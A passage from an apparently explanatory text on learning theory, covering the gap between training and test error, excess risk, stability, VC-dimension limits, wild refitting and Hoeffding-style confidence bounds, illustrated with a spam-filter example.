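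The argument also doesn't account for approximation error, since it compares $\hat f$ only with other members of the class. In Sutherland's polynomial fits, the measured gap is −0.69 for the constant and 0.11 for the cubic, yet the constant's test error is more than three times the cubic's. Both fits minimize the training error within their own classes, but the constant's class is too simple. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, describe this as the downside of simple classes, where the gap stays small because bad training performance correctly predicts bad performance on new data.

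### Rules that generalize and rules that are consistent

The 2004 *Nature* paper by Poggio, Rifkin, Mukherjee and Niyogi had already given the two goals separate names. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define them through averages over training sets. A learning rule *generalizes* if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)\big| \le \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}(n),$$

and it is *consistent* if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)] \le \varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(n),$$

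where both bounds shrink to zero as $n$ grows. A rule has either property "universally" if one bound works for all distributions. (They warn that some authors use "consistent" for the two properties together.)

A rule that always returns the same predictor generalizes universally, but it is consistent only if that predictor is the best one. A rule can also be consistent without generalizing, though this is less obvious. There are examples in Vapnik's "general learning setting", where an example $z$ needn't have a label and the loss can be any bounded function of the predictor and $z$.

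In one of these examples, $z$ is a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a continuous distribution. The learner picks a finite set of numbers and has a loss of 1 if the next draw is not in the set, and 0 otherwise. The chance of hitting any finite set is zero, so every choice has a population risk of 1 and an excess risk of 0. Empirical risk minimization returns a set that contains all the training numbers, so its training error is 0 and the train-test gap is 1, the largest possible.

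This consistency doesn't mean much, because there was nothing to learn. It also depends on the distribution. If the numbers came from a million unknown values, all equally likely, some finite set would have zero risk, but a learner could not identify it from 10,000 draws.

The other example does not have this weakness. The learner again names a finite set, but now the loss is 1 if the next draw *is* in it. The best choice is the empty set, with a risk of 0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an odd rule that returns the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise returns the sample itself. A continuous distribution produces no repeats, so the rule returns the sample. Its training error is 1, since every training number is in the set, and its population risk is 0, so the gap is −1.

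This rule is consistent for every distribution. It can fail only by returning a set that later draws are likely to hit. But if the numbers in the sample had a large total probability, one of them would probably have come up twice, and the rule would have returned the empty set. The proof makes this precise by bounding the total probability of the numbers missing from the sample, and the resulting excess risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

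With the empty set as $f^*$, the two examples give mirror images of the identity.

| Learner's loss is 1 if the next draw is | Gap | Difference in training error | Sampling error of $f^*$ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside the set | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| inside the set | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Empirical risk minimization can also produce a large gap and a large excess risk on a problem that another rule solves. Suppose the learner has to find the centre of a cloud of points, but each example is missing some coordinates. The loss of a guess is its distance from the point, measured only along the coordinates that are present. Suppose also that all the points are at the origin and each coordinate is present half the time. With 10 examples, the chance that a particular coordinate is always missing is 1 in 1,024. If there are more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance that at least one is always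 missing exceeds 63%. A guess one unit away from the origin along that coordinate has a training error of 0 and a population risk of 1/2. The origin also has a training error of 0, but its population risk is 0. Empirical risk minimization can return either guess, so it can end up with a gap and an excess risk of 1/2.

A sensible tie-break does not prevent this failure in general. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this by adding a small term to the loss and letting the number of coordinates be infinite, which makes the minimizer unique. Its risk is at least 1/2 no matter how many examples there are, while the risk at the origin is at most 0.01. The problem is still learnable, because adding a penalty on the squared length of the guess, and weakening the penalty as the data accumulate, brings the excess risk down like $1/\sqrt n$.

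They then prove how the properties fit together. Call a rule an *asymptotic* empirical risk minimizer if its training error approaches the lowest in the class. For a learnable problem, any two of the following imply the third:

- the rule is an asymptotic empirical risk minimizer
- the rule generalizes
- the rule is consistent

A rule that generalizes and nearly minimizes the training error is consistent on any problem, learnable or not. By the averaged identity, its expected excess risk is at most its expected gap plus the amount by which its training error exceeds the minimum. The other two implications also require the lowest training error in the class to be a good estimate of the lowest population risk. This holds for learnable problems but fails in the first number-naming example, where the lowest training error is 0 and the lowest population risk is 1.

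In ordinary classification, a learnable class has uniform convergence, so every rule that chooses from it generalizes. A consistent rule's gap therefore can't stay large as the sample grows, and the strange examples above have no counterpart. Hsu's nearest-neighbour method had an excess risk near zero and a persistent gap, but it doesn't contradict this, because it draws on a class so rich that no algorithm could learn it at one rate for all distributions. A small gap still doesn't imply a small excess risk, since the constant filter is an ordinary classifier.

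Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show that any learning rule can be modified to have a small gap. The modified rule learns from only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples, but the training error is still computed on all of them. With 10,000 messages, the filter would learn from 100. The other 9,900 would act as a test set, so the "training error" would be close to the population risk. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the average size of the gap is $3/\sqrt n$, which is 3 percentage points here. The modified rule is still consistent if the original was, but the filter is probably worse, despite the better guarantee on its gap, because it learns from only 100 messages.

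### Stability

Uniform convergence is a property of the class. Another way to control the gap is to look at the algorithm and ask how much its output depends on any single example. Remove example $i$ from the training set, retrain, and call the result $\hat f^{-i}$. In the MIT slides *Learning Theory*, an algorithm has leave-one-out cross-validation stability if

$$\big|\ell(\hat f^{-i}, z_i) - \ell(\hat f, z_i)\big| \le \beta_n$$

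with probability at least $1 - \delta_n$, where $\beta_n$ and $\delta_n$ go to zero as $n$ grows. (Here $\ell(f, z_i)$ is the loss of $f$ on example $i$.) The slides add two further conditions for general algorithms: removing an example should hardly change the population risk or the training error.

Assuming a bounded loss, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, prove that stability of this kind is sufficient for generalization for any algorithm whose output doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Under the same assumption, they prove that it is necessary and sufficient for the consistency of empirical risk minimization.

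The predictor $\hat f^{-i}$ is trained without example $i$, so its expected loss on that example is its population risk. The training set for $\hat f$ includes all $n$ examples, so its average loss over them is its training error. The expected change in loss when an example is left out is therefore the expected population risk after training on $n-1$ examples, minus the expected training error after training on $n$. This is the expected train-test gap, apart from the effect of training on one fewer example.

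For empirical risk minimization, removing example $i$ from the training set never lowers the loss on that example. Going from $\hat f$ to $\hat f^{-i}$ can't lower the total loss on all $n$ examples, because $\hat f$ minimizes that total, and it can't raise the total on the other $n-1$, because $\hat f^{-i}$ minimizes that one. The difference between the two totals is the loss on example $i$, so it can't go down. Large changes therefore can't cancel on average, which is why a fairly weak form of stability is enough.

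The step from a small gap to consistency is the three-term identity again. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2004), in *On Stability and Concentration of Measure*, subtract the loss of $f^*$ from every other loss, which amounts to writing the identity as

$$\underbrace{R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{sampling error of } f^*} = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f^*)}_{\ge\, 0} + \underbrace{\hat R(f^*) - \hat R(\hat f)}_{\ge\, 0}.$$

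For empirical risk minimization, neither term on the right, the excess risk or $\hat R(f^*) - \hat R(\hat f)$, can be negative. The sampling error of $f^*$ goes to zero as the data accumulate, so if the gap also goes to zero, both terms must too. For other algorithms, $\hat R(f^*) - \hat R(\hat f)$ can be negative, and the argument fails. The constant filter is as stable as an algorithm can be, since removing a training message doesn't change it.

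Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out a limit to the 2006 result. The argument that stability is necessary for *learning*, and not just for empirical risk minimization to succeed, assumes that learnable problems have uniform convergence. This holds for classification and regression but not for finding the centre of the cloud. They prove that, in the general setting, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule is also an asymptotic empirical risk minimizer. The rule with the shrinking penalty is such a rule. Its penalty keeps it stable, which controls the gap, and weakening the penalty brings the training error towards the minimum.

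### Least squares, with numbers

In linear regression we can calculate every term in the identity. Our example has 100 training points, 20 coefficients and noise of variance 1. We assume that the linear model is correct and that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. The best predictor in the class is then the true regression function, whose population risk is 1. This is also the Bayes risk, so the two kinds of excess risk are equal.

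The true coefficients would have an average squared error of 1 on the training points, in expectation. Least squares does better because it can bend 20 coefficients towards the noise. It absorbs a fraction $p/n = 20/100$ of the noise, and the expected training error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right) = 0.80.$$

The absorbed noise increases the error on new data. With the same 100 inputs and new labels, the expected error is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n) = 1.20$, by the in-sample formula from the University of Toronto's notes.

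The optimism is therefore $1.20 - 0.80 = 0.40$. The statistician Bradley Efron found a formula for it that covers any method of fitting under squared loss:

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big).$$

It comes from expanding $(\tilde y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2 - (y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2$, where $\tilde y_i$ is the new label at $x_i$. The squared terms cancel in expectation because $\tilde y_i$ and $y_i$ have the same distribution, which leaves $2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i \hat f(x_i)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde y_i \hat f(x_i)]$. Since the new label is independent of the fit, this difference is twice the covariance between the old label and its fitted value.

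The covariance measures how strongly each label influences the prediction at its own input. It is zero for a constant predictor fixed in advance. For least squares, the covariances add up to $\sigma^2 p$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2 p/n$. Mallows' $C_p$ adds this to the training error to give an unbiased estimate of the error at the same inputs.

Optimism in this sense isn't quite the train-test gap, because new data usually bring new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, argue that predicting at fresh inputs is the more realistic setting for most applications, though much of statistics assumes fixed ones. They show that the extra error for least squares is

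$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[X^\top X\big]\Big)$$

when the linear model is correct, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, this works out to $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1) = 20/79 \approx 0.25$. The population risk is therefore about 1.25.

So the expected gap is $1.25 - 0.80 = 0.45$ and the expected excess risk is 0.25. The remaining 0.20 is how much lower the expected training error is for the fitted coefficients than for the true ones. Using the gap to estimate the excess risk would therefore give a value 80% too high.

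The same formulas give the figures for other sample sizes, still with 20 coefficients.

| Training points | Training error | Error at same inputs | Population risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

The ratio of the expected gap to the expected excess risk is $2 - (p+1)/n$. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, the ratio is nearly 2, because fitting the noise lowers the training error by about as much as it raises the population risk. As $n$ falls towards $p+1$, the ratio approaches 1. The fit then predicts new labels much less accurately at fresh inputs than at the training inputs, so fitting the noise raises the population risk by much more than it lowers the training error.

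Rosset and Tibshirani prove that least squares never has a lower expected error at fresh inputs than at repeated training inputs, even if the linear model is wrong. This isn't always true of ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. A heavy penalty can make the variance, and sometimes the overall error, smaller at fresh inputs than at the training inputs.

These figures are averages over training sets, and the gap on a single training set can be quite different. With 1,000 points and Gaussian noise, the training error has a standard deviation of about 0.044, which is more than the expected gap of 0.040, and the gap is negative for nearly a fifth of training sets. The excess risk is never negative and varies less, with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of less than 0.01.

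## Why is excess risk so hard to bound for very large hypothesis classes?

If the class can fit many more examples than the engineer has, every learning algorithm does badly on some data distribution, so no useful guarantee can cover all distributions. This affects bounds on the train-test gap as much as bounds on excess risk, at least when they hold for the whole class. Excess risk has the additional difficulty that, even if the algorithm has found a nearly optimal predictor, showing this takes evidence that no other predictor in the class is much better.

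### Learning in the worst case

Theorists usually measure the size of an infinite class of classifiers by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some predictor in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight-line boundaries in the plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3.

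*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of a neural network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers grows like $WL\log W$ at practical depths. The constants are loose, so we will use a VC dimension of ten million for a network with ten million weights.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension. In Sutherland's version, for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some predictor in the class makes no errors, but the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a predictor with an error rate of at least 1/8.

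The proof uses a shattered set whose points are all equally likely, with each point labelled by a coin flip. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a predictor that matches these labels. But the training examples give no information about the labels of the other points, so the algorithm gets half of those wrong on average. Since this is an average over all labellings, the algorithm must do at least this badly on at least one of them.

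With 50,000 examples and a shattered set of ten million points, the training set covers at most 0.5% of the points. The algorithm's average error is at least 49.75%, barely better than guessing. The best risk in the class is zero, so all of this error is excess risk.

For larger samples there is a lower bound that shrinks as data accumulate. If $d$ is the VC dimension, then for every algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64,

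$$R(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{320\,n}}.$$

For the ten-million-weight network, this is 5 percentage points at 12.5 million examples and 1 point at about 312 million. The formula doesn't apply at 50,000 examples, where it would give 79 points, because random guessing has an excess risk of at most 50. The no-free-lunch theorem covers samples that small. Empirical risk minimization achieves the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so no other algorithm can improve on it much in the worst case.

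Uniform bounds on the train-test gap fail here too. On the same shattered set, the class contains a predictor that labels every training point correctly and every other point wrongly. Its training error is 0 and its population risk is at least 99.5%, so a bound that covers every predictor in the class must allow a gap of at least 99.5 percentage points. In binary classification, learnability and uniform convergence both hold exactly when the VC dimension is finite, so studying the gap through uniform convergence has no advantage over studying excess risk.

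These results are about a worst case that is quite artificial. The hard distribution has labels with no pattern, and it changes with the algorithm and the sample size. By contrast, networks with around ten million weights get about 95% of test images right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Sutherland points out that every algorithm fails on some distribution, but the world is not uniformly random, and some classes work better than others in practice. We can't tell which ones from the VC dimension. If we reverse all of a class's predictions on some fixed set of inputs, its VC dimension stays the same, but a good class may become a terrible one.

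### Showing that nothing else is much better

Once the engineer has trained a network, a test set can estimate its population risk, and therefore its train-test gap, with a precision that doesn't depend on the size of the hypothesis class. But the network's excess risk also depends on the lowest population risk in the class.

Training other predictors can only give an upper bound on this lowest risk. If the engineer's network has an error of 5% and a colleague trains another network in the class with an error of 4%, then the lowest risk is at most 4%, and the engineer's excess risk is at least 1 percentage point. An upper bound on the excess risk requires a lower bound on the lowest risk, which must hold for every network in the class, including those that nobody has trained.

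One lower bound is available for any class. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error of the best predictor $f^*$ can exceed its population risk, and the lowest training error in the class is no higher than that of $f^*$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat R(f) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The spam filter had a training error of 2% on 10,000 messages. If that was the lowest training error in its class, the best risk is at least 0.8% with 95% confidence. This bound is true but weak, since we assumed the best risk was 4%. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is useless.

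Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, examine whether a cleverer method could do better. They require a lower bound to be valid for every data distribution, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The answer depends on $N$, the number of points that the class can interpolate, and there are three regimes:

- If the class is small relative to the sample, the lowest training error is close to the lowest risk, and the simple bound above is informative.
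- If $N$ is much larger than $n^2$, no valid lower bound is informative.
- In between, the class may fit the training data perfectly, so that the simple bound fails, but the general impossibility result doesn't apply either.

The impossibility proof compares two ways of drawing the data. Let $\hat L$ be any valid lower bound on the class's best risk. Draw $N$ points from the true distribution $P$, put them in an urn, and then draw $n$ points from the urn with replacement. These $n$ points are independent draws from the uniform distribution over the urn. The class can interpolate all $N$ points, so its best risk on this distribution is zero. Since $\hat L$ is valid for every distribution, it is positive with probability at most $\alpha$.

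Next, draw the $n$ points without replacing them. They are then an ordinary sample from $P$. The two procedures give the same result unless the first one draws some point twice, and the probability of that is at most $n^2/(2N)$, as in the birthday problem. So for an ordinary sample from $P$,

$$\Pr(\hat L > 0) \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

The engineer can't tell a noisy world, in which every network makes mistakes, from a world with only $N$ possible messages, in which some network gets every message right. The argument also works if the class can't interpolate the $N$ points. In that case, $\hat L$ rarely exceeds the lowest training error the class could reach on all $N$ points.

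The table gives the limit for 50,000 examples and $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Points the class can interpolate | $n^2/(2N)$ | Highest possible chance of a positive lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 125 | No limit |
| 1.25 billion | 1 | No limit |
| 2.5 billion | 0.5 | 55% |
| 25 billion | 0.05 | 10% |
| 250 billion | 0.005 | 5.5% |

The result therefore starts to be informative at around 25 billion points, and gives no information about a class that can interpolate ten million. With ten million points in the urn, 50,000 draws would include about 125 repeats. A real sample of photographs would have few or none, so the engineer could tell the two samples apart.

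The result is weak for our network even if we assume the largest capacity its weights allow. Ten million 32-bit weights take up 320 million bits, so the network can't fit every labelling of more than 320 million points. At that capacity, $n^2/(2N)$ is still about 4. If the network can fit every labelling of ten million points, the result becomes strong only for samples of about 1,000 or fewer.

This particular proof doesn't rule out a useful lower bound for the network, but that doesn't mean one exists. Müller and colleagues have a separate result for linear models that covers much smaller capacities, so the $n^2$ threshold isn't a general boundary between possible and impossible.

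When the theorem does apply, it also limits how tight an upper bound on excess risk can be. Suppose the learned predictor has a 5% error rate, a test set shows that its population risk is at least 4.5%, and some method gives a valid upper bound $U$ on its excess risk. Then $4.5\% - U$ is a valid lower bound on the best risk in the class, apart from a small additional chance of error. By the theorem, a valid lower bound is rarely positive, so $U$ must nearly always be at least 4.5 points. It can hardly improve on the trivial bound of 5 points, which holds because the best risk can't be negative. Excess risk over Bayes is no easier to bound, because any lower bound on the Bayes risk is also a lower bound on the best risk in the class.

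### Low risk, smoothness and simple competitors

Still, a trivial bound on excess risk is sometimes enough. If the loss is never negative, the best risk isn't either, so the excess risk is at most the population risk. If a classifier has an error rate of 0.3%, no other predictor, in its class or outside it, can beat it by more than 0.3 percentage points. At an error rate of 5%, the excess risk could be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, so this bound doesn't settle whether the classifier is close to the best.

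Assumptions about the distribution also help. The urn argument needs a lower bound that holds even in a world of $N$ memorized points, where two almost identical messages can have unrelated labels. If the probability of spam changes smoothly with the text, this can't happen, so disagreements between near neighbours show how noisy the labels are. Müller and colleagues point to known rates for excess risk under mild assumptions.

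Smoothness alone does little to reduce excess risk when the inputs have many dimensions. Charles Stone showed that for regression functions that can't change faster than some fixed rate, the best achievable excess risk under squared loss shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+k)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ is the number of input dimensions. For 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this is 0.004 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, which gives 0.99, so 50,000 examples would barely reduce the excess risk. Networks that do well on such images must be exploiting much more structure than smoothness.

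Another kind of assumption limits the noise in the labels. If the probability of each label stays well away from 50%, the excess risk for a class of VC dimension $d$ can shrink at a rate close to $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. But the faster rate doesn't help until $n$ exceeds $d$.

Knowing the convergence rate also isn't enough to calculate a bound on excess risk, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, says that these constants are hard to know for any specific problem, and that there is usually no clear way to estimate them or the Bayes risk from data. The practical alternative is to compare several classes on a validation set, which finds the best candidate but doesn't show how far it is from the best possible predictor.

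It is possible to get a guarantee for an enormous class without any assumption about the distribution, by asking for less. The idea is to compete well with simple predictors and less well with complicated ones. Choose a programming language before seeing the data, and let $|f|$ be the length in bits of the program for $f$ (no program may be the beginning of another). Then choose the predictor that minimizes the training error plus a penalty of $\sqrt{|f|\log 2/(2n)}$. For a loss between 0 and 1, Sutherland shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the result satisfies

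$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{|f|\log 2}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

for any competitor $f$ fixed in advance. The size of the class doesn't appear, and the class can include every program in the language.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the chosen predictor is at most 9.5 points worse than a given predictor with a 1,000-bit program. For a competitor that takes ten million bits to describe, the allowance is over 800 points, which is vacuous. The engineer doesn't know how long the program for the best predictor is, so this bounds the excess risk over simple predictors and not over the class. (Finding the minimum would also take an impractical amount of computation.)

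### Wild refitting

A recent method tries to bound excess risk without measuring the size of the class at all. Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, treats the training procedure as a black box that the engineer can run again on altered labels. The loss is squared error and the inputs are fixed, so the new data have the same inputs as the training data. Each label is $y_i = f^*(x_i) + w_i$, where $f^*$ is now the true regression function and $w_i$ is noise. The excess risk over Bayes is the average squared distance between $\hat f$ and $f^*$, and expanding the squares gives

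$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2 = \big[\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)\big] + 2\cdot\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

Wainwright's "optimism" is half of Efron's, and it refers to one training set where Efron's is an average. It measures how far the fit has followed the noise. The engineer can't compute it, because the noise is unknown, but can imitate it:

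1. Compute the residuals, which are the labels minus the predictions of a pilot predictor (often $\hat f$ itself).
2. Flip the sign of each residual with probability 1/2, multiply it by a chosen noise scale $\rho$, and add it to $\hat f(x_i)$ to make an artificial label.
3. Retrain on the artificial labels.

In the artificial problem, the engineer knows both the true function, $\hat f$, and the noise, and can therefore compute the "wild optimism", which is how far the refit followed the noise.

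In the least-squares example from the previous section, with 100 points, 20 coefficients and noise of variance 1, the true optimism is 0.20 on average. The average squared residual is the training error, 0.80. Refitting fits a fifth of the artificial noise, so the wild optimism is about $0.2 \times 0.80\,\rho = 0.16\rho$. This estimate is too low at $\rho = 1$ and about right at $\rho = 1.25$.

Wainwright's theorem uses a larger scale as a safety margin, requiring the refit to be at least twice as far from $\hat f$ as $\hat f$ is from $f^\dagger$, the function the method would return if the labels had no noise. In the example, this requires a $\rho$ of about 2.2, which gives a wild optimism of 0.36, nearly double the true value. The distance to $f^\dagger$ is unknown in practice, but a second theorem gives a way to bound it by refitting at different scales.

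The engineer can't compute the full bound, because its two other terms depend on unknown quantities. The first term allows for chance. It shrinks as the sample grows, but at 95% confidence it is about 1.5 in the example, far more than the excess risk of 0.20. It depends on the largest noise value, which the engineer doesn't observe. The second term, the "pilot error", depends on how far the pilot predictor is from $f^*$, which is also unknown. Wainwright argues that this term should be small compared with the wild optimism if the pilot is reasonable.

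The identity also contains $\hat R(f^*)$, the average squared noise. If the class contains $f^*$ and the algorithm minimizes the training error, the bracket is at most zero and the engineer can drop it. Otherwise the engineer needs to know the noise level, whose average is the Bayes risk. This doesn't matter for comparing two methods on the same data, because $\hat R(f^*)$ is the same for both.

The noise values must be independent and symmetric around zero, though some can be much larger than others. (Without symmetry, the bounds get worse by a constant factor.) For the theorem that bounds the distance to $f^\dagger$, the training method must also be "firmly non-expansive" around $f^*$. If adding noise $u$ to the true values changes the predictions by $v$, this means that

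$$\sum_i v_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i u_i v_i.$$

Least squares over a convex set of functions satisfies this condition. The functions a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set. Wainwright notes that the condition can hold locally for some non-convex sets, but an engineer would have to show that it holds for the network in question.

A more basic problem is that the standard version of wild refitting breaks down for networks that interpolate, which belong to the very large classes that make the method attractive. If $\hat f$ fits every label exactly and also serves as the pilot, all the residuals are zero. The artificial labels are then the predictions of $\hat f$, which fits them perfectly, so the wild optimism is zero at every noise scale, while the true optimism is the whole average squared noise. The engineer would need a separate pilot that doesn't interpolate, and the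 result would depend on how good that pilot was.

Wainwright's experiments include removing noise from images with a method based on deep networks. Wainwright had the original images and could compare the estimates with the true error. With Gaussian noise, a scale of 1.15 was enough to make the estimates upper bounds on the true error, and choosing the amount of smoothing from the estimates worked as well as choosing it from the original image. With heavier-tailed noise, a scale of 1.30 was enough, but at 1.0 the estimates were far too low and sometimes negative. A user without the original image would have to choose the scale from the theory.

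Two later papers extend the method. *Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) covers single-number predictions under Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error. The inputs are still fixed, and the loss's curvature must stay between two positive limits. In the paper's examples with predicted probabilities, this means keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, return to squared loss and allow new inputs. They also replace the full retraining with several refits on much smaller data sets, since nobody wants to train a large model twice. They call excess risk "arguably the most fundamental metric for assessing generalization performance". Their guarantee assumes that

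- the class contains the true regression function
- the noise is bounded
- the Fourier coefficients of every function in the class shrink at a minimum rate
- the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants.

Hu and Simchi-Levi consider the Fourier condition mild and show that many standard networks satisfy it. The other conditions are more restrictive. Assuming that the class contains the true function rules out approximation error, so the method can't show that the engineer has chosen a poor class. Assuming a density with a positive lower limit is reasonable when each input consists of a few measurements, but not when it is a photograph, because random static would then turn up as often as pictures of real things, up to a constant factor.

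### Estimating the Bayes risk

A lower bound on the Bayes risk, which doesn't involve the class, would be enough to bound both kinds of excess risk. Such a bound is hard to get from an ordinary data set, which has only one label for each input. The soft labels mentioned earlier add the missing information. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that message $x$ is spam, the Bayes risk under zero-one loss is the average of the smaller of $\eta(x)$ and $1-\eta(x)$.

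The estimate is accurate only if the soft labels are. If the true probability of spam is 99% for some group of messages and the labellers always put it at 90%, the estimated Bayes risk for that group is 10% instead of 1%. An engineer relying on this estimate could conclude that a filter with a 10% error rate on those messages could not be improved. Language models can supply soft labels cheaply, but *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* reports that it is still difficult to get good soft labels from them. The same paper suggests that a model whose test error is close to or below the Bayes risk may have trained on the test set.

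A simpler option is to collect two labels for each message. If the labels are independent draws from the true distribution, they disagree on a message with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, and the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at least half of that. So the Bayes risk is at least half the average disagreement rate, whatever the distribution and however large the class. For the spam problem, if every message had a 3% chance of carrying the less likely label, the labels would disagree on 5.8% of messages, and the Bayes risk would have to be at least 2.9%. A filter with a 5% error rate would then have an excess risk over Bayes of at most 2.1 points, apart from sampling error. This only works if the second label is a new draw. If a message is spam because its recipient never signed up for the newsletter, asking the same recipient again gives the same answer and doesn't measure the noise.

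## How does a small train-test gap give a confidence interval for population risk?

By definition, the population risk of the learned predictor is its training error plus its train-test gap:

$$R(\hat f) = \hat R(\hat f) + \text{gap}(\hat f).$$

The engineer knows the first term. If somebody has proved that the gap is at most $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with the same probability

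$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + B.$$

The spam filter has a training error of 2%, so a $B$ of 4 percentage points at 95% confidence would mean a population risk of at most 6%. If the proof also limits how far the gap can fall below zero, it gives a lower bound too, and the two bounds form a confidence interval. Neither bound involves the best predictor in the class, so the proof doesn't have to show what untrained predictors could achieve.

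### Why measuring a small gap isn't enough

The bound $B$ has to come from somewhere other than the test set. Suppose the filter makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test messages, so its test error is 5% and its measured gap is 3 points. Adding the measured gap to the training error gives $2 + 3 = 5\%$, which is the test error again. A second filter with an error of 5% on both sets has a measured gap of zero, but the test set gives the same interval for its population risk. Once a developer has reported a model's test error, reporting a small measured gap adds no information about its population risk.

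*Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) uses the measured gap to test whether the training error is close to the population risk. If the true gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in size, then the measured gap on $m$ test examples exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/2}$. With 10,000 test messages, a measured gap of more than 2.7 points is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the true gap is more than 1.4 points. Schmidt lists three possible explanations for such a result, which the test can't distinguish: an unlucky test set, overfitting, or test data from a different distribution.

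If the filter has the lowest training error in its class, the three-term identity lets us use the measured gap to bound the excess risk over the class as well. A measured gap of 3 points would put the excess risk at no more than about 3 points, plus an allowance for chance in both samples. Schmidt similarly argues that overfitting matters even when the test error is good enough, because a large gap leaves open whether the class contains a better predictor.

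### One predictor, fixed in advance

The simplest bound on the gap is for a predictor $f$ that somebody chose before seeing the data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from Hoeffding's inequality in its exponential form. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tn(R(f) - \hat R(f))}\right] \le e^{nt^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean. Applied to the exponential, it gives

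$$\Pr\big(R(f) - \hat R(f) > s\big) \le e^{nt^2/8 - nts}.$$

This is true for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = 4s$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The same argument works in the other direction. Splitting $\delta$ between the two gives an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

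People usually apply this to a test set, because the trained filter doesn't depend on the test messages. With 10,000 test messages and 95% confidence, the interval is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that a precision of one point requires about 15,000 examples, compared with the 10,000 that the normal approximation suggests. The 15,000 figure covers errors in one direction only, and covering both directions requires about 18,400.

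Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the largest possible variance, that of a filter which is wrong half the time. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give two sharper test-set bounds. The Chernoff bound says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R, R) \le \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\log(a/b) + (1-a)\log\big((1-a)/(1-b)\big),$$

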